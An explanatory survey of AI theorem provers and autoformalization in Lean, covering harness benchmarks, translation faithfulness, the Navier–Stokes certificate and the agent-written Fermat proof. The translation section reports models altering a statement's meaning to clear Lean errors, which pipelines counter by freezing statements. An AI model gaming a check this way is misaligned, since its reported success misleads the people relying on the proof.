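AxProverBase is another simple loop around a general model. After each round of feedback, the model writes a complete new proof. Moalla and colleagues ran it and h1 with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the same 100 Putnam problems, with up to $20 for each. AxProverBase solved 18 problems, and h1 solved those 18 and 51 more.

Much of the difference came from ordinary engineering. On one 1972 problem, AxProverBase spent its $20 on 287 attempts to compile a proof. Of these, 175 failed because the file tried to load a nonexistent part of the Mathlib library, and 84 had syntax errors. h1 solved the problem for 15 cents, with 20 small edits. Its file loads all of Mathlib from the start, which prevents the loading error. Small edits also save money, because companies charge up to a hundred times more for text a model writes than for text it rereads from a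 cache.

The harness can even change which model scores higher. Gemini 3 Flash trails Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, but in h1, with the same $20 limit, it solves 69 problems and Opus 4.5 solves 61. The ranking in the table above could therefore shift somewhat in another harness.

The differences are smaller with better harnesses but still large. On FATE-X, Opus 4.8 solved 63 problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. It solved 73 when Moalla and colleagues gave Claude Code h1's instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. One reason for the gap between 73 and 83 is that Claude Code lets the model decide how to respond to a rejection. On one problem, the model in Claude Code submitted the same file 170 times, while h1 had the model edit the file after each failure and eventually found a proof.

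AxProverBase, a respectable system when it appeared, solved 54.7 per cent of PutnamBench, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Hilbert, a more elaborate system that pairs a general model with Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 55.9 per cent but used about 450 times as many tokens. Even compared with AxProverBase's weaker harness, a specialised prover seemed to add little to the score for the extra tokens.

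### Where a prescribed workflow helps

Some harnesses set how the model organizes its work, for example by having it plan first. Goedel-Architect draws up a graph of lemmas and has separate agents prove them. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, it solved 597 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in four runs that started from English proofs. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in one run, at an estimated $1.08 per problem compared with $1.47 for Goedel-Architect. Goedel-Architect's baseline was a simple agent that solved 54.5 per cent of a 200-problem sample in 32 attempts. The same model solved 89 per cent of the full set in one attempt with h1, so the baseline made the lemma graph look more valuable than it was.

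*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and lets it consult other models. One of these, based on Gemini 3 Pro, writes and checks proofs in English. The full system solved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems. Without the Gemini-based model, it solved four, and Opus 4.5 alone in h1 solved seven.

For A5, the hardest problem, Numina's developers switched to a special workflow with a coordinator, several subagents, a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of about $1,000. GPT-5.2 alone in h1 solved all 12 problems, including A5 for $81.52, but took about two and a half times as long as Numina in total. Opus 4.5 evidently needed help from other general models while proving in Numina, and this dependence ended once a single model, GPT-5.2, was good enough to work alone.

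Moalla and colleagues found two problems that a specialised system could solve but h1, using the same model, could not. The first is a theorem in group theory from FormalQualBench. MerLean, a harness that repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller ones, proved it with Opus 4.7 in just over three hours. Eleven attempts by h1 with that model failed, after 255 hours and $6,000. Opus 4.8 also had not proved it when its run ended, but GPT-5.6 Sol did.

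The second is the Erdős problem about digits in base 3 and base 4. The full version of Nexus solves it in half its attempts, while the basic version has only about a 10 per cent chance of solving it in ten attempts. All sixteen attempts by h1 ended when Lean timed out, which Moalla and colleagues attribute to their interface and not to the loop. This problem is the best argument for giving a general model AlphaProof as a tool.

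But LEAP also solved this problem, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no specialised prover. It stores goals and lemmas in a graph, where a goal can have several alternative plans. Proving every lemma in any one plan proves the goal, and if a plan fails, its lemmas remain available to the others. LEAP's success suggests that dividing the work into lemmas was what mattered on both problems.

### Is a cheap open model a weak one?

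DeepSeek V4 Flash is the best evidence that a system can prove many formal theorems without a leading general model. Its output costs $0.28 per million tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With h1, it solved 598 Putnam problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 670 at about eight times the cost per problem. It also solved 50 of the research conjectures, as many as AlphaProof, with a spending limit of less than 30 cents per problem.

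It also solved 43 problems on FATE-X, against a published score of 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a specialised prover from the French company Mistral. The two results used different harnesses as well as different models. Because of a configuration error, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran without h1's notes between rounds on FATE-X and the research conjectures, so its scores on both may be too low. On PutnamBench, the notes had raised its total from 554 to 598.

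DeepSeek V4 Flash is weak only in that it is well behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap is wider on the graduate algebra of FATE-X than on contest problems. It is still a general model, so its success is no evidence that a narrow model could do the same.

Specialised provers still have an advantage on a small budget. On 100 Putnam problems in h1, Leanstral 1.5 was the cheapest way to solve any number up to 72, ahead of both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moalla and colleagues had to estimate Leanstral's cost from the price of a similar Mistral model. Beyond 72 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest, and it solved 99.

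That advantage may not carry over to everyday work in Lean. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 gaps that people left as `sorry` in real Lean projects, from course materials to research. The table gives the share each system filled. The models in the middle rows had 32 independent attempts, and the system in the last row had up to 16 rounds of feedback.

| System | Gaps filled (%) |
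|---|---|
| Lean's standard tactics, no model | 8.4 |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 7.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 11.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with feedback and search | 30.3 |
| All systems tested, combined | 35.7 |

Goedel-Prover-V2 did better than Qwen 3, a model from the general family it was built on, so the extra training helped. But it filled barely half as many gaps as Gemini 3 Flash with the same number of attempts. Letson and colleagues suggest that the specialised provers had been trained mostly on competition problems and older versions of Lean, and that filling a gap in someone else's proof was a new kind of task for them. The researchers also ran these provers without feedback. Because the provers are far smaller than the leading general models, the test compares the systems available to users and doesn't show what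 specialised training could achieve at equal size.

### Provers that companies sell

Several of the strongest systems belong to companies that publish little about them. Of these, Harmonic's Aristotle is the closest to AlphaProof. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026), it combines a model fine-tuned for proof search with a tree search and a separate pipeline that reasons in ordinary language. In Kung and colleagues' tests, Aristotle solved 9 of the 12 Putnam 2025 problems and 48 per cent of their Olympiad-style set. LEAP, which has no specialised model, solved all 12 Putnam problems and 70 per cent of the Olympiad-style set.

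Aleph, from the company Logical Intelligence, plans subproblems, checks them in Lean and updates its plan. According to *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), it used GPT-5.2 when it solved 668 PutnamBench problems, so it depends directly on a general model. It has since solved all 672, at about $74 per problem. Moalla and colleagues also solved all 672, for an estimated $17.86 per problem, after eight more tries at each of the last two problems and some corrections to the benchmark's statements.

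Axiom's AxiomProver solved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. For Putnam, the company released the proofs but no full description of the system, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its success comes from a general model.

### Hidden training, contamination and single runs

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows how much formal mathematics their models trained on. It may be a lot, since Lean can grade the models' attempts automatically. If GPT-5.6 Sol practised on millions of Lean problems, it is partly a specialised prover. The gains between models would then reflect training in formal proof as well as better general reasoning, and the two effects could not be separated using the harness results.

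Contamination is a smaller worry for the main conclusion. The models may have seen the older Putnam problems, but Moalla and colleagues used models that predate the problems or their solutions where they could. They chose GPT-5.2 for Putnam 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the 2026 Olympiad. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six Olympiad problems for about $8 each, and it also settled eight of 236 targets that Formal Conjectures had marked as open.

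Small differences between systems mean little, because most of these results come from one run per problem. When Moalla and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 four times on FormalQualBench, it proved 7, 6, 8 and 6 theorems. They used the best of these runs in their comparison with OpenGauss, a system that directs Claude Code through a cycle of planning and review and proved 8 theorems. A typical run would have proved one or two fewer. MerLean's overall lead of one theorem on the same benchmark could also be luck, although eleven failures on the group theory problem are harder to explain by luck.

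## Does translating mathematics into Lean require general language understanding?

The provers described so far all began with a statement that a person or another model had written in Lean. Lean's kernel rejects wrong proofs, but it cannot detect a statement whose meaning differs from the original mathematics, so the translator has to get the meaning right.

### One sentence, two theorems

A textbook might say of a sequence of real numbers that every term is at most some constant M. Here are two ways to write that in Lean:

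```lean
def SharedBound (a : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop := ∃ M, ∀ n, a n ≤ M
def SeparateBounds (a : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop := ∀ n, ∃ M, a n ≤ M
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". In `SharedBound`, a single M has to work for every term, so the sequence 1, 2, 3, … fails. In `SeparateBounds`, each term can have its own M, so every sequence satisfies the definition, since M can be the term itself. Both definitions compile, but a mathematician chooses `SharedBound` without hesitation, partly because of the word "constant" and partly because nobody would bother to define a property that every sequence has.

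The harm depends on whether the wrong reading appears in a theorem's assumption or its conclusion. A standard theorem is that every increasing sequence with a shared bound converges. If the assumption is translated as `SeparateBounds`, which lets each term have its own bound, the theorem becomes false, and 1, 2, 3, … is a counterexample. In "every convergent sequence has a shared bound", the phrase is in the conclusion, so `SeparateBounds` makes the theorem trivially true. A prover will then prove it in one line, and the mistranslation will look like a success.

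The translator often has to supply things that the author never wrote. *AIProver* (2026) points out that authors leave out assumptions, such as that a ring is commutative or that a set is nonempty, and that a model that guesses wrong gets no signal of its mistake. *Sage* (2026) explains that questions are even harder to translate because someone must first guess the answer, as Gemini did for AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad. "Find all x with x² = 2x" can become the claim that the solutions are 0 and 2, which contains an answer that the question did not give, or the claim that the solutions are the numbers x with x² = 2x, which is trivially true.

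### From controlled English to general models

One old approach is to restrict the English to a controlled natural language, which has a fixed grammar and vocabulary so that a conventional program can parse each sentence in exactly one way. The proof checker Naproche accepts such a language, which reads like stiff textbook prose. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, argued for the approach in a 2019 essay. This approach needs no language model, but a person still has to do the hard part of the translation, which is rewriting the mathematics in the restricted language.

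*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) traces learned translation of mathematics into formal languages back to 2018, when researchers treated it as ordinary machine translation but had few English statements paired with formal versions to train on. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues showed general language models a few examples of translation into Isabelle, and the models then translated about a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly. The models had not been trained for this task, so the ability must have come from what they had learned from text and code in general.

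### How accurate translation is now

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested models on translating 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two general models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Only GPT-5.2 judged the two newest models. Each model except the GPT-5.2 agent had one attempt and no tools.

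| Translator | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Two specialised provers (Kimina, Goedel) | 4.6 to 6.2 |
| Three specialised formalizers (Herald, Kimina, StepFun) | 10.1 to 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 agent, with Lean's errors, search and drafts from Herald | 57.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3 |

The provers often ignored the instruction to translate and started proving. GPT-5.2 scored low with one attempt mostly because its Lean was weak, not because it misread English. Only 54 of its translations compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of those. When it could see Lean's error messages, 203 compiled, but the judges rejected 76 of them. A model can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement says. This seems to have happened more often in longer runs, since the judges accepted 83 per cent of translations from runs of one or two steps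 and 11.5 per cent from runs of 19 to 24.

The true accuracy of the newest models is probably higher than 83 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 translations by these models that compiled but failed the test, and the review found only four real errors. In most of the others, GPT-5.2 failed to recognize an unusual but correct translation, or the textbook statement itself was flawed. But the two models may have seen these textbooks in training, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work.

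The specialised formalizers did worse than the general models, and most of their rejected translations were actually wrong. Drafts from Herald added only about one percentage point to the GPT-5.2 agent's score, which is within the noise. But these formalizers are small models, so the test does not show what specialised training could do for a model the size of GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests of faithfulness

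If a trusted Lean version of a statement already exists, a prover can test a new translation by proving that the two are equivalent, as AlphaProof did for Gemini's translations. But a prover that can prove two statements can also prove them equivalent, even if they are as unrelated as "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", so the test becomes less reliable as provers improve.

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts how one statement may be turned into the other when testing whether they are equivalent. The permitted steps are rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or equivalence from the library, changing variables, and weakening a claim. On 100 pairs that differ in meaning, assembled to expose weak tests, an older method called BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq's method accepted none. The restriction also makes the method miss equivalent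 pairs, and on a standard test set its search recognized only 65.6 per cent of them. All such methods compare a translation with a trusted version, so a translation that copies a mistake in that version will pass.

Another test is to translate the Lean back into English and compare the result with the original. *AIProver* explains that this direction is easier because every hypothesis is explicit in a formal statement, so the model only has to put the statement into words. The typical faults are omissions and loose paraphrase, and a paraphrase can also hide an error in the Lean.

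One textbook statement used by Zhang and colleagues is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's Lean version looks the same. However, Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption but does not contain the identity. An English paraphrase of the Lean would very likely use the phrase "closed under products and inverses" and match the textbook.

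Human readers also disagree about such cases. Three reviewers gave the matrix statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed 76 to 91 per cent of the time.

Scale is a bigger problem. In 2026 Meta announced a translation of 26 textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations, checked mostly by other AI systems. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, quote Lean users who read parts of it. Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error.

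Trying to disprove a translation catches some errors that readers miss. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on open problems from Formal Conjectures, it found short disproofs of several Lean statements that did not match the original conjectures. One was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. It states that every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops can shrink to a point has the same shape as a three-dimensional sphere. The Lean version lacked a hypothesis, and such an omission can make the theorem false. Without the word "closed", for example, ordinary infinite space would be a counterexample. Maintainers have since fixed most of the faulty statements.

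*The Faithfulness Gap* notes that trying to disprove a translated statement cannot catch a wrong translation that happens to be true. This check also misses false statements that the prover is too weak to refute, though it misses fewer as provers improve.

Newer pipelines check the meaning of a statement as part of translating it. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), one agent translates a statement, another compares its meaning with the source, and a third repairs it until the checker finds no mismatch. The pipeline then freezes the statement before proving starts, and changes it only if the prover finds a gap in it. This prevents the prover from altering the statement to make it easier to prove, but a model still judges whether the translation matches the source.

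### Is faithful translation impossible in principle?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, p. The textbook defines N as the least whole number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

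The algebra is trivial if r exists. But the equation may have a solution for every n, in which case N and r do not exist and the remark refers to nothing. On this account, a faithful translator must translate the passage if N exists and refuse otherwise.

No program can always decide this. Bastounis and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by the number of nested limits needed to solve it. The halting problem, deciding whether a given program ever stops, needs one limit, and no ordinary program can solve it. Deciding whether N exists needs two when there are nine or more unknowns, because a program has to rule out infinitely many possible solutions to know that one value of n works, and there are infinitely many values of n to try. More complicated definitions of N can need any number of limits. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation in general is harder than any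 problem that a finite number of limits can solve.

A translator that keeps trying until Lean accepts something can get the mathematics wrong. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the set whose least element would be N is empty, and N does not exist. A translator can still define N with `sInf`, Lean's function for the least element of a set, which returns 0 for an empty set of whole numbers. Lean then computes r = 1 and accepts the algebra.

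The theorem rules out a translator that answers correctly for every text in an infinite family, but it allows one that is right about almost everything people write and sometimes answers "I don't know". Similarly, people can prove that particular programs halt even though the general halting problem is undecidable. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer general models to narrow ones, since its limit applies to both.

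A translator can avoid the problem in this example by writing the presupposition into the statement: if N is the least such number and r = 1/(N + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean can prove this whether or not N exists, and the author still has to prove separately that it does. Bastounis and colleagues might object that this is no longer the author's statement, but a careful editor would probably read the passage this way. Still, the practical danger they identify is real, because default values such as the 0 from `sInf` let a statement compile even when it refers to a number that doesn't exist.

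### What the Navier–Stokes certificate covers

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. It released the proof both as an English paper and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and found that they differ.

One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. A pressure estimate in the paper depends on one measure of the fluid's velocity. The Lean estimate also depends on a measure of how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and its proof is different. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra at each passage, it described the mismatch in about three minutes.

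They conclude that the Lean version gives no assurance that the English proof is right. In a smaller example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted its proof.

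They do not dispute OpenAI's theorem or say that the English proof contains an error. In their words, the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". According to the repository's description, copied on codekk's *NavierStokesAndEuler* page, the Lean files prove that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and smooth outside forces for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The files also prove a similar result for flows that repeat in space. These results match two alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem. A proof of either result can use the weaker estimate with m + 5 derivatives if every later step works with it, and Lean's kernel has checked that they all do.

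Many mathematicians who use Lean want only a certificate that their result is correct. Liehr and colleagues advise authors to make sure that the Lean theorem is the one they intended, since the code for a one-off check has no other purpose. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that after about ten hours of classes he could confidently check that the results of his own papers had been translated correctly. On this view, the Lean proof can use a different argument from the original. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, notes that people who formalize proofs by hand often look for a different argument on purpose. One project on sphere packing replaced a technical part of Maryna Viazovska's proof with a more direct argument.

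It matters to anyone who reads the English paper to learn why the theorem is true, or who wants to use its estimate with m + 4 derivatives in another proof. The certificate does not cover that estimate. Bastounis and colleagues are right that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing, unless someone checks a faithful Lean version of it lemma by lemma.

### Returning the question to the author

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that does this lemma-by-lemma work with the author's help. It first splits a paper into definitions, lemmas and theorems. A reviewing agent then checks whether each statement is correct and has exactly one sensible reading. If the context settles the meaning, the agent writes that reading down where the author can see and change it. Otherwise it stops and asks the author. The author also decides on any repair that would substantially change a main result.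 Other agents translate and prove the statements only after these steps.

The developers tried the system on their own paper about estimating the effect of a treatment during extreme events. For the paper's seven results, it recorded 94 interpretations that the text left implicit, or about 13 per result. The text did not answer four other questions, such as whether a certain constant could depend on the sample size, and only the authors could settle them.

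The system also found that five of the seven results did not hold as printed. It constructed a case in which the main formula gives 3/2 but the true value is 3/4. The authors accepted weaker versions, and Lean checked proofs of all seven. This was a small test by people who knew both the tool and the papers well, but it shows that a better language model may not remove the last ambiguities, because some of the missing information was known only to the authors.

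### Where a narrow translator could be enough

A narrow translator can work when the vocabulary is small and each sentence has one reading. The laws in the Equational Theories Project are already formulas, so they hardly need translating. Olympiad geometry nearly meets these conditions, though Gemini still mistranslated a quarter of the problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language could express. Controlled English could make narrow translators work in any field whose authors were willing to write in it. AlphaProof showed that a prover can learn from training problems even when many of them are mistranslated.

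For ordinary undergraduate textbooks, the evidence favours general models but doesn't settle the question. Part of the skill is specific to Lean. GPT-5.2 failed mostly at writing valid Lean, and avoiding the error in the matrix example takes knowledge of Mathlib's conventions. Textbooks also use a limited range of English, and Mathlib already contains most of the definitions, so the translator mainly has to choose among them. A model pretrained only on mathematics and code might translate them well. To find out, someone would have to train one at the size of a leading general model and test it on the same 227 statements.

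Research papers are the least promising case for translation without general language understanding. They introduce new definitions, and their assumptions may be many pages from the theorems that need them. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an expert review that found an AI agent weaker at choosing definitions than at completing proofs. Taylor's instructions to mathematicians are written for people who subscribe to a leading general model. A person can translate a single theorem by hand, but formalizing a long proof may require thousands of intermediate statements, too many for most authors to write.

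## What did it take to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and whole research papers?

In August 2026, AI agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. They also wrote about 30,000 intermediate statements, far more than most authors could write by hand. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, lacked much of the mathematics that his proof uses. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024. The project has £1 million for five years, in which Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

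### Eleven days in August

The agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, they all ran on a general-purpose internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher with a group at Columbia University, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. People wrote the one-line statement to be proved but no other mathematics or Lean. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

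The agents built on a lot of earlier human work. They followed Buzzard's published plan for the opening steps and adapted 106 files from his project and from an earlier Lean proof of a special case. For the main argument they used a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. A solution to Fermat's equation with a prime exponent p would produce an equation called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve is modular, which means that counting its solutions modulo each prime gives numbers that match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Theorems by Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then imply that there is another modular form, of a kind that does not exist, so Fermat's equation cannot have such a solution.

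Buzzard's project follows a more modern proof. In his Xena blog post *FLT* (2026), he notes that the agents' argument works only when p is at least 17. The earlier Lean proof covers every odd prime below 37, so this leaves no gap.

### A graph of 29,511 theorems

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that, according to DAPLab (2026), Peng and Shuze Chen built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. On Prove2Me, each theorem is a card in a shared graph. An agent can prove a card by assuming the statements of other cards, which then need proofs of their own. Lean compiles the proof against those statements alone, so dozens of agents can work at once without waiting for each other. Each card also has an English description, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

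Other agents usually checked that a card's statement was true before anyone worked on it, because a false statement anywhere in the graph wastes the work built on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a false lemma that got past one reviewer on the last day. Another agent caught it by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished the part they needed that evening.

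The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs, and about 13 million lines of Lean. The agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce it. That would cost about $180,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's output price of $30 per million tokens, not counting the text the agents read. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so the team compiled everything as a single Lean project, which depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed the final statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda also accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator himself. Anyone can read the final statement, so there is little risk here of a misformalized theorem.

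### Why others can reuse so little of it

On Xena, Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the work, since he was already 99.9 per cent sure of the proof. He is impressed, however, that AI formalized thousands of pages of literature in 11 days. He is continuing his own project, which will add general definitions to Mathlib and produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

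The agents' code serves neither purpose well. It takes almost six hours to compile on a machine with 96 processor cores, nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, counted 60,475 files in the agents' code, with a median length of 63 lines, and 8,312 in Mathlib, with a median of 186.

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude's answer included counts that anyone can check against the public code. Roughly 40 per cent of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When Lean moved from version 4.30 to 4.33, 19 per cent of the main proof files needed individual repair. Much of the duplication arose because the agents proved each card in isolation, which let them work in parallel but left them without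 a shared set of small lemmas.

Many of the deep theorems are also narrower than their names suggest, because the agents proved only the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. The papers define a modular curve by several equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean version requires only matching coefficients. Asher found no mathematical error, but also no proof in the code connecting the two definitions. The final theorem is unaffected, because the kernel checked the argument using the Lean definitions. But a number theorist who wanted the geometric version would first have to prove that connection.

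### How Scott Armstrong divides the work

In September 2025, people still planned such projects in detail. According to a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Math Inc.'s system Gauss worked from a dense written plan for a strong form of the prime number theorem, and people rewrote the plan when Gauss got stuck.

*Autoformalization is now very easy*, by the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026), describes how quickly formalization became easier. In April 2026 he and Julia Kempe finished formalizing De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory, which shows that solutions of certain equations are continuous even when their coefficients are very irregular. By October he and his collaborators had formalized seven more results and papers in two to three weeks. One was a 145-page paper of his own, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. Another was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits how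 large the set of points can be where a fluid's motion breaks down, and which took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines.

Armstrong starts by putting the source papers in a folder, preferably several accounts of the same theorem, and gives the agents instruction files on organizing a large Lean project. Claude Opus 5.5 orchestrates the work. It has GPT-6 Astra find the published proof that would be easiest to formalize, and another copy of Opus check that choice. Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, then writes a detailed outline.

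The orchestrator next manages construction of a graph of the whole proof. Agents write the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and freeze them, so no agent can later make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement. Up to eight copies of GPT-6 Luna, a very cheap model, and four of Sonnet fill in the proofs, and Sonnet also audits the results. For especially difficult code, the orchestrator can replace up to two copies of Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

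Armstrong's impression from using the models is that Luna gets about 80 per cent of its work right, and he says Sonnet and Sol repair the rest. He does not say whether he means 80 per cent of the lines, the lemmas or the attempts. The figure also depends on the stronger models, which choose a convenient proof and help cut it into pieces before Luna starts, and which write the hardest code. Armstrong also contributes his own expertise, since the projects are in or near his field. Nobody has run one of these projects with Luna in every role.

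The method is cheap enough for individual researchers. Armstrong uses several $200 subscriptions and a server with many processors. In a small experiment at Anthropic, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

### What the cheap models can do alone

Meta's *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each model gets without help from stronger ones. Experts wrote Lean statements for 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, many of them MIT courses. They chose theorems that are not in Mathlib but are close enough to what it covers to attempt. The model receives the statement, the definitions needed to state it and the textbook's proof. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib, and it may spend up to $200 on each theorem.

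When a model's conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The table's third column gives the number of theorems each model solved before its first summary. The last column gives each model's typical cost relative to the cheapest model's, on the 129 theorems that all nine models solved.

| Model | Solved, of 341 | Solved before first summary | Relative cost |
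|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 200 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 176 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 79 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 96 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 79 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 106 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 9.7 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model, solved as many theorems as Claude Fable 5 but usually needed much longer conversations. Even with the extra time, it solved far fewer than GPT-6 Astra, which solved 66 theorems that no other model could and missed only one that another model solved. DeepSeek solved about 64 per cent of the theorems Astra did, which is roughly comparable to Armstrong's 80 per cent. In his projects, the cheap model also has the advantage of working on problems that others have already divided into manageable pieces.

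But these scores may understate what the cheap models can do. When a model gives up early, the harness tells it to keep working, which gained DeepSeek 39 theorems and Gemini 41. DeepSeek still gave up on all 161 theorems it failed, and none of those runs used up its $200. It might have proved more if the harness had kept prompting it to continue.

### Building what Mathlib lacks

Arnal and colleagues conclude that a theorem's difficulty depends less on its field than on how much supporting theory the model has to build. In GPT-6 Astra's successful solutions, supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94 per cent of the proof code, and 73 per cent of the solutions introduced new definitions. The longer Astra's solution to a theorem, the fewer models had solved it (correlation −0.84). Length could partly reflect other kinds of difficulty, but individual cases also support the conclusion. On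 Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where curves meet, Claude Opus 5 stopped after 442 lines in the benchmark's own harness, before finishing the main theory. In Claude Code, it wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof.

Supporting theory is hard to build without running Lean. On theorems with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 163 of 230 with its tools and 6 when it had to answer in one go. Removing just the Mathlib search tool made almost no difference, because the models could still search the library's files directly.

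The textbook also made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 theorems with it and 200 without it, at a slightly lower effort setting than in the table. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' mathematical knowledge. The models presumably learned standard graduate mathematics during pretraining, so their results depend on a general model's weights even when the task doesn't seem to require reading. The textbook result would not carry over to a new research paper, whose argument no model has seen.

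### Research papers and a specialised prover

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of the same name, which was tested on two such papers with GPT-5.5 in all four of its roles. A Blueprinter reads the paper and writes a Lean file containing every statement, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems with the statements that people supplied. Workers then prove one statement each, starting with those whose dependencies are complete. If a Worker reports a fault, a Refiner repairs the affected part of the dependency graph.

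A Worker cannot change the statement it has to prove. It first looks for signs that the statement is wrong, testing it on small or extreme cases where possible. One Worker showed that a faulty estimate would imply 1 ≤ 0. In another case, the agents found that a bound held even for a series with no finite sum, because Lean defines such a sum as 0, and they added the missing condition.

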